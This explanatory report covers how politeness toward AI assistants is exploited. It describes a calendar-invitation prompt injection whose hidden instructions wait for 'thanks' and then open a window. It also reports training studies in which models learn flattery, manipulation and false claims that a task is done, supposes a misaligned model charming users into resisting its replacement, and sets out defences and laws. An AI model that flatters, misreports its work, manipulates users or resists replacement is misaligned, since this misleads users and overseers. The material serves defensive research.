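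People also thank assistants that have failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small model practise shopping for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that the users seemed to approve of, as judged by a separate model. One user, for whom the assistant had bought nothing, said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judging model gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the assistant trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its performance fell to almost nothing.

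Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. It mistook 1 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of the next five runs did well for two weeks but later declined, perhaps because clear verdicts were so rare.

Interpreting users' thanks more accurately didn't help in a customer-service test where customers couldn't see the company's database. They sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it hadn't made, and the reader understood them correctly, so 80 per cent of the conversations it chose for training were failures. After training, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 per cent of the exam tasks, down from 23 per cent. Mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline, because training only on real successes also lowered the figure, to 13 per cent. Tests like these become less realistic when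 simulated users' manners differ from real people's.

### Whether training on feedback helps

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on about 8,400 replies that users had seemed to approve of, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78 per cent of the time. When they trained the same original model on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred its answers 75 per cent of the time. The original model had not been trained as a chatbot, so most of the improvement probably came from training on conversations of any kind.

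Liu and colleagues trained two models to favour replies that drew praise and avoid those that drew criticism. One model then did worse on a benchmark of difficult requests, while the other did about the same or better, depending on which conversations the researchers used.

The case for using feedback rests more on complaints than on thanks. A developer can learn what was wrong with an answer from "I said YES or NO only", but can rarely learn what was right from "thanks". In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise answers that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when given the criticism and 70 per cent of the time without it. A smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent. These rates are approximate, because the automatic judge often disagreed with human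 checkers on real conversations. The researchers removed all positive feedback before they began, so the study didn't test whether thanks are useful.

Developers have good reasons to want some feedback from users. Han and colleagues point out that expert raters may not share ordinary users' priorities. Peng and colleagues found that a reward model was better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many people. Small reward models trained on their filtered data were also more accurate than much larger ones on some benchmarks, but not all. The evidence supports using complaints and checked successes, but it gives little support for treating a bare "thanks" as proof of a good answer.

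### Pleasing users without a plan

In these experiments, models learned to do whatever earned approval, which sometimes meant deceiving people. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might also use courtesy deliberately, charming users so that they approve its requests or object when the developer tries to replace it. None of these studies shows a model doing this.

The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. It often wrote about manipulating users, usually on the grounds that this was for their own good. But the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Because they had rewarded this model for manipulation, the text could be a justification it learned along with the behaviour.

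*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a more gradual path, in which agreeable replies bring a user back, she reveals more about herself, and the assistant uses that information to steer her. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism to test, since no study has established the whole sequence. An assessor can check for the learned habit now, without settling whether a model could have a plan. But the checks may miss a deliberate strategy, because a model that had one might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

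### Auditing the signal and the model

The audit should start with tasks that have verifiable outcomes, such as bookings, sums and code. For each answer, the assessor records whether it was right, whether it flattered the user, whether it claimed the job was done, and whether the user could see the result. Comparing how often users thanked the assistant for each kind of answer shows what training on thanks would reward. The assessor can also check later events for thanks that came too early, as when a user thanks the assistant for a booking and then complains that it doesn't exist.

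Some people thank an assistant for everything and others never do, so the assessor should compare right and wrong answers given to the same person. The assessor also shouldn't count silence as disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user likes an answer from whether she reacts to it, because the feedback depends on both. To measure the effect of flattery, the operator can randomly vary the tone of correct answers without changing the facts, which avoids giving anyone a wrong answer on purpose.

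Because thanks is rare, these comparisons need a lot of data. Distinguishing a thanks rate of 8 per cent from one of 12 per cent takes about 880 answers of each kind, and distinguishing 1 per cent from 1.5 per cent takes about 7,700. Testing the reward model is quicker because it doesn't require users. The assessor can add "bye!" or a compliment to an answer, or put a mistake into it, and see how the score changes. If a compliment raises the score more than a mistake lowers it, training will tend to favour a flattering answer with a mistake over a correct answer without the compliment.

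The assessor should then compare the model with a version saved before the feedback training. Both versions should answer the same questions from simulated users, some of whom have thanked the assistant for agreeing with them, some for correcting them, and some not at all. The user should be wrong in half the cases, and some users should ask for an honest opinion. If the new version agrees more with all users who are wrong, training has made it less willing to correct people in general. If it agrees more only with those who have thanked it for agreeing, it has learned to treat those users differently.

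An average over ordinary users can hide the second result. If 2 per cent of users reward harmful answers, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four of them. The assessor should therefore make these users a much larger share of the sample than they are in reality, and report their results separately. The test conversations should also resemble those used in training, since the model may have learned to respond to details that a general benchmark lacks.

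## Scoring the risks and choosing defences

These tests may have turned up a calendar invitation that can make an assistant open a window, a companion app that sends pleading messages when people try to leave, and a model that flatters users because of its training. Fixing these problems takes time and money, so the assessor has to decide which to tackle first. Nassi and colleagues faced the same decision with their attacks on Gemini and published a scoring method with their results. The method works fairly well for attacks by outsiders, but badly for the slower harm that operators and training can cause.

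### A method from car security

The method is adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The assessor rates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, then looks up the combination in a table.

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The last column below gives the scores for the invitation that opened a window when the user said thanks.

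| Factor | Scores 3 if the attack needs | Scores 0 if the attack needs | Window attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own, such as spyware | 3 |
| Expertise | Little understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | No particular moment | A chance that comes about once a year | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | Details of the assistant's internal design | 2 |
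| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 |
| User interaction | Nothing from the user | A lot from the user, such as typing in her details | 2 |

A mean of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely", 1.8 to 2.4 as "likely", 1.2 to 1.8 as "moderately likely", 0.6 to 1.2 as "unlikely", and anything lower as "very unlikely". These labels describe how practical an attack is, since none of the six factors covers whether anyone wants to carry it out.

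For impact, the assessor considers four kinds of damage to the user (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and keeps only the worst rating. Losing more than $10,000 is critical, and so is having a stranger watch her on live video. A deleted meeting is minor because she can easily put it back. The two ratings then give the risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
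|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

### The score for a window that opens on "thanks"

The six scores for the window attack add up to 15, so their mean is 2.5, which makes the attack "very likely". Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical, because someone could photograph the user in her home. Only the higher impact rating counts, so the risk is "critical". Based on the safety impact alone, it would have been "very high".

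Only the last factor reflects the user's behaviour. Nassi and colleagues scored it 2 because people often ask about their meetings, and they didn't score the thanks separately. But the attack needs both the question and the thanks. If a user asks about her calendar every day and says thanks after 6 per cent of the answers, she sets off the attack about once every 17 days. An assessor could reasonably call that infrequent and score the factor 1. The mean would then fall to 2.33, the likelihood to "likely" and the risk to "very high". A score of 0 would lower the mean to 2.17 but leave the risk at "very high".

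How often people say thanks therefore makes very little difference to the score. It is only part of one of six factors, and the method averages them, so needing only a cheap laptop can offset a trigger that hardly ever occurs. But the attack works only if every condition holds. In an invented example, an attacker sends the invitation to 1,000 people, 800 of their calendars accept it, and 200 of those people ask the assistant about their meetings while the invitation is there. The attack can reach 12 people if 6 per cent of those 200 say thanks, and 120 if 60 per cent do. That tenfold difference in victims would move the risk by one grade at most.

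An assessor should still report the number of polite users beside the grade, as an estimate of how many people an attack would reach.

### Before and after the fixes

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their text lists 14 threats, of which four are critical, two very high and four high, making ten out of 14, or 71 per cent. They may have counted the calendar and email versions of the video-call attack separately, since 11 out of 15 is 73 per cent.

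All the threats except phishing got the same likelihood score, so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. It still helps in deciding what to fix first, because it puts leaked emails and open windows ahead of boilers and lights, which rank ahead of unwanted investment tips.

The researchers then estimated the risk with several defences in place. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level expertise, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. The scores became 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, averaging 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". Six threats fell to medium, four to low and four to very low.

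This is a judgement about how hard the defences would be to beat, and the researchers did not test it by attacking the improved system. The result is also very close to a boundary. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, that factor would rise from 0 to 1 and the mean to 1.33, which would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the six medium threats to high. Nassi and colleagues also gave every class of threat the same reduced score, although all five defences applied to the window attack and only one applied to an attack that misuses the calendar's own tools.

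### Harm that has no attacker

The operator of a companion app already has the equipment, the access and the users' messages. Scoring those factors would only confirm that it could exploit users' goodbyes. Whether it does depends on its targets, what its customers will tolerate and what the law allows, and the six factors cover none of these.

The impact scale has a worse problem, because it considers only one user and one incident. In De Freitas's experiment, the reply that promised "one more thing" kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer. An assessor would have to rate that as negligible, or minor if it upset the user a little, and the risk would score no higher than that of a deleted meeting. But if a million people lost 82 seconds every evening, together they would lose nearly 23,000 hours each evening. The scale has no place for this calculation, though the true figure might be much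 lower, since people may get used to the trick.

When the risk comes from training, there may be no attacker, and so no expertise or preparation to score. If a model learns to say "all done!" because users thank it when it does, the people who later get a false report may never have thanked it.

For these slower harms, an assessor should drop the single grade and report how many people the behaviour affects, how much each of them loses, and how long it could continue before anyone noticed. The report should give the loss for the worst-off group as well as the average, because an average can understate harm concentrated in a small group. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to harm only 2 per cent of its simulated users. The report should also say whether the operator can reverse the harm by restoring an earlier model.

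### Comparing the defences

No single change covers every way of exploiting courtesy, and the evidence for the available defences is uneven.

| Defence | Main target | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give courtesies no power to trigger or authorise actions | Planted instructions that wait for thanks | Follows from the design of the attack, with no published trial | Misses attacks that wait for other words |
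| Ask the user to confirm the exact action | Actions she did not request | Google's internal tests | Interruptions, and approval out of habit |
| Screen app names | Word squatting | A laboratory test on two voice platforms | Blocks some honest names and misses sound-alikes |
| Let users leave at once | Pressure after a goodbye | One audited app already managed it | Less time spent in the app |
| Keep thanks out of the reward, or correct for it | Flattery and false reports of success | Mixed results from training experiments | Loses information about tone |
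| Reduce human-like cues | Feelings of obligation | Mixed, and it varies by country | Less comfort for people who want it |
| Say that the assistant is a machine | Mistaking it for a person | Weak as a defence against obligation | Very small |

### Taking power away from polite words

The planted text that opened the window listed four triggers: "thank you", "thanks", "sure" and "great". An operator could stop all four from working with ordinary code that blocks every tool when a message contains only a courtesy. The assistant could still reply "you're welcome", but it couldn't open the window. "Sure" needs an exception because people also use it to approve things, so the code should accept it only as the answer to a question about one named action. The block also shouldn't apply to "thanks, now book the later train", which contains a request.

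This takes little effort, but an attacker can get round it by choosing another word. Nassi and colleagues propose a broader rule that doesn't depend on the wording. Once the assistant has read outside material, such as an invitation, it may not start another component until the user approves. The drawback is that users would have to approve many harmless actions, since people often want an assistant to read an email and then act on it.

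Someone who approves 20 actions a day says yes more than 7,000 times a year, and may never see one she should refuse. Confirmation therefore works best if operators save it for actions that are harmful or hard to undo. For the rest, Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, or a notice afterwards with an undo button. An undo button can switch a lamp back off, but it can't recall an email that has reached a stranger's server. The researchers left the countdown out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it relies on the user to notice the problem.

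Voice-app stores can screen names, as Google did, but its filter missed rivals with names that sounded the same but were spelled differently. A platform could instead remove a final "please" from the user's command before looking for a match, so that an app would gain nothing by adding "please" to another app's name. This would make an honest app called "Pretty Please" harder to open, and it wouldn't stop sound-alikes.

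### Making it easier to leave, and harder to feel obliged

To let users leave at once, an operator can have the app send one short farewell and then nothing more until they come back. Closing the chat whenever the word "bye" appears would be too crude, since a user may be asking how to say it in Korean, so a visible exit button is safer. The wellbeing app Flourish already lets people go without pressure. Doing this lowers the operator's engagement figures, and a company that gives up those extra minutes may lose them to a rival that doesn't, which is a good argument for a rule that binds all companies.

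Reducing human-like cues is less certain to work. A human face kept people polite for longer in the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, but people can be polite without feeling obliged. Hiniker and colleagues propose going further, with a "hive mind" in which a team of chatbots serves each user in place of one stable character. They got the idea from people with AI partners, who found that a model upgrade could weaken their attachment. One said that afterwards "it doesn't feel like my relationship at all anymore". A rotating team would spare users that loss by preventing the attachment from forming. Hiniker and colleagues offer the idea for discussion in a workshop paper, without a trial.

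Some users would lose something they value. De Freitas told Karpas that his team had earlier found that companion chatbots made people less lonely. Hiniker and colleagues accept that a therapy chatbot may work better if the user feels a connection. They judge attachment by whether it serves a specific goal of the user's. They also want chatbots to steer people back towards other people, for example by helping someone write a difficult message to a friend.

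Disclosure is the remedy that lawmakers have adopted most widely. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 American state laws, all of which require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, told Karpas that this approach is based on a misunderstanding of the problem. Her team found that almost all users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. In the 1990s, children and adults fed their Tamagotchis, egg-shaped toys with a digital creature on the screen, even though they knew the creatures weren't alive.

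The robot experiment by Horstmann and colleagues supports her. The people who heard Nao beg can't have mistaken a small plastic robot for a person, but some still left it switched on. A notice still helps anyone who can't tell a machine from a person, such as someone who takes a call from a realistic voice. It might also do more if it appeared at the right moment, such as a line beneath a pleading farewell saying that nobody is waiting for an answer, but that would need testing.

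### What to do with thanks in training

The simplest way to keep a model from trying to elicit thanks is to leave thanks out of the reward signal, but developers have to choose the replacement carefully. Hiniker and colleagues argue that developers should never optimise for engagement or attachment, because rewarding long sessions and return visits would also reward a model for clinging to users and picking fights with them.

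A developer who wants to learn about tone can correct for the problem instead, by counting thanks only when a separate check confirms that the answer was right. A flattering but wrong answer then gets no credit, however pleased the user was. Flattering answers would still have an advantage among the correct ones, so the developer would have to measure flattery separately and subtract its effect. The correction also limits such training to tasks with checkable results, and it doesn't guarantee a better model. When Kongsilp trained a customer-service assistant only on real successes, it still got worse.

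### Whether users should stop being polite

If courtesy creates openings for attackers, users could stop being polite. This defence has some merit because it is free, users can adopt it without waiting for the operator, and an attack triggered by thanks will never fire on someone who doesn't say thank you.

Šekrst and Karlić give another reason to think courtesy is needless. A chatbot has no face to protect, in Goffman's sense, so a bare command works just as well functionally. Polite words also take computing power. Šekrst and Karlić cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that users' courtesies cost the company tens of millions a year, though he called it money well spent.

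Politeness has too mixed an effect on the quality of answers to settle how a user should address an assistant. Mehta and colleagues collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses, using five levels of politeness and three kinds of earlier conversation (polite, rude or none). Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone, with scores that varied by 11.5 per cent, while GPT-4o Mini was less affected by rudeness. The researchers scored eight qualities, including clarity, depth and readability, but not factual accuracy, so a polite user may get a better-written answer that is no more likely to be true. Developers have also replaced these models since, so a user in late 2026 has little reason to choose her tone to get better answers.

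The best-known argument for staying polite is that it benefits the user. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle calls politeness to AI "a sign of respect" that people show to themselves. She worries that someone who gets used to barking orders at software will start to treat people the same way. The evidence in the article is thin. Some parents had complained that their children became less respectful after using Siri and Alexa, and in 2018 Google added a feature called "Pretty Please" to encourage children to ask nicely. These complaints don't show that the devices caused the change, and adults may be less impressionable because their habits are older.

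Autumn Edwards, who studies communication, says in the same article that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots because customers expect less of a machine. A user therefore can't always be sure that her insults reach only software, and some of these workers have described serious psychological effects from the abuse they received.

Both arguments are stronger objections to cruelty than to plain commands. Someone can type "translate this" all day without insulting anyone. Anthropic made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it adopted a rule against sustained cruelty to its models, which doesn't require anyone to say thanks.

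Giving up courtesy does very little to protect a user. To avoid the window attack, she would have to drop "sure" and "great" as well as her thanks, and she would still be exposed to an instruction that any word can trigger. Being blunt doesn't make her check the assistant's answers either. It could also make the reward signal worse. If the users who worry about manipulation are also the ones who notice mistakes, and they stop saying thanks, the remaining thanks will come from users who notice fewer mistakes.

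Nassi and colleagues argue that security shouldn't depend on users, most of whom are not experts. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't depend on users changing their manners. A user who likes to say thank you can keep doing so, and she gains more from reading the message before she replies "sure, go ahead" than from giving up the thanks.

### The law in the United States

Tobey and colleagues found that companion-chatbot laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and that laws in nine other states would take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also include protections for minors, generally including reasonable measures to prevent emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer.

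New York's existing law requires a reminder that the companion isn't human at least once a day, and again in chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul also signed a ban on "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s on 28 October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

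The ban, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 such features. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, alive or has human emotions. It may not claim a personal relationship or the role of an authority figure, make emotional appeals, flatter the child, or ask about the child's feelings beyond what the child has raised. It also may not use personal matters the child mentioned in an earlier session. This restriction would make it harder for a model to learn which children reward flattery. Operators must apply the ban to every user they haven't established is an adult. They face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order them to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

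The law covers much more than companion apps. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The later text exempts customer-service, research and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else, so a general-purpose assistant is still covered.

California's definition of a companion chatbot is narrower. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the chatbot must be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The text published by the law firm Sidley also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotions. An ordinary smart speaker that opens the wrong app when a user says "please" is therefore not covered.

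Governor Gavin Newsom approved Adam's Law, a stricter law for children, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, praising a child excessively, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, the chatbot can't keep memories between conversations, send push notifications, or talk to a child for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also assess the risks before release and submit to independent audits.

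New York and California would probably treat the farewell tactics differently. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal, so New York's ban clearly covers it when the user is a child. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" was the most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiment, but it doesn't obviously match any of the 12 features because it expresses no feelings and contains no flattery. The attorney general could add it by regulation. California's law fits this tactic better because it requires operators to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks.

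Adults get much less from either law, but they may have a claim under ordinary consumer protection law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 on that basis, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### The law in the European Union and China

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects people of any age. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if the techniques impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

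The requirement of significant harm probably excludes a clingy goodbye that takes up a minute. A chatbot that talked someone out of her savings would be a much stronger case. It is less clear how Article 5 treats a habit that a model picked up in training. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't the objective, but an operator could point to the word "purposefully" and argue that nobody planned the habit. Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for that duty.

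China regulates emotional attachment more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026, as reported by Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation, they apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in China. The December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuous", so a tool that makes an occasional friendly remark has a better case for exemption under the final definition.

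A Just Security analysis contrasts this with the American state laws, which concentrate on children and suicide, and argues that the United States should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. Chinese regulators also issued rules in March 2026 requiring an ethics review for AI work that may pose ethical risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health needs an expert review too.

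The December draft also required providers of emotional support to offer a convenient way out and forbade them to stop users from leaving, according to the summary in Zhitong Finance's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025). When a user asked to leave, by button or keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Under that wording, a companion that answered "bye" by promising one more thing would have broken the rule, even if the user was an adult and didn't mind.
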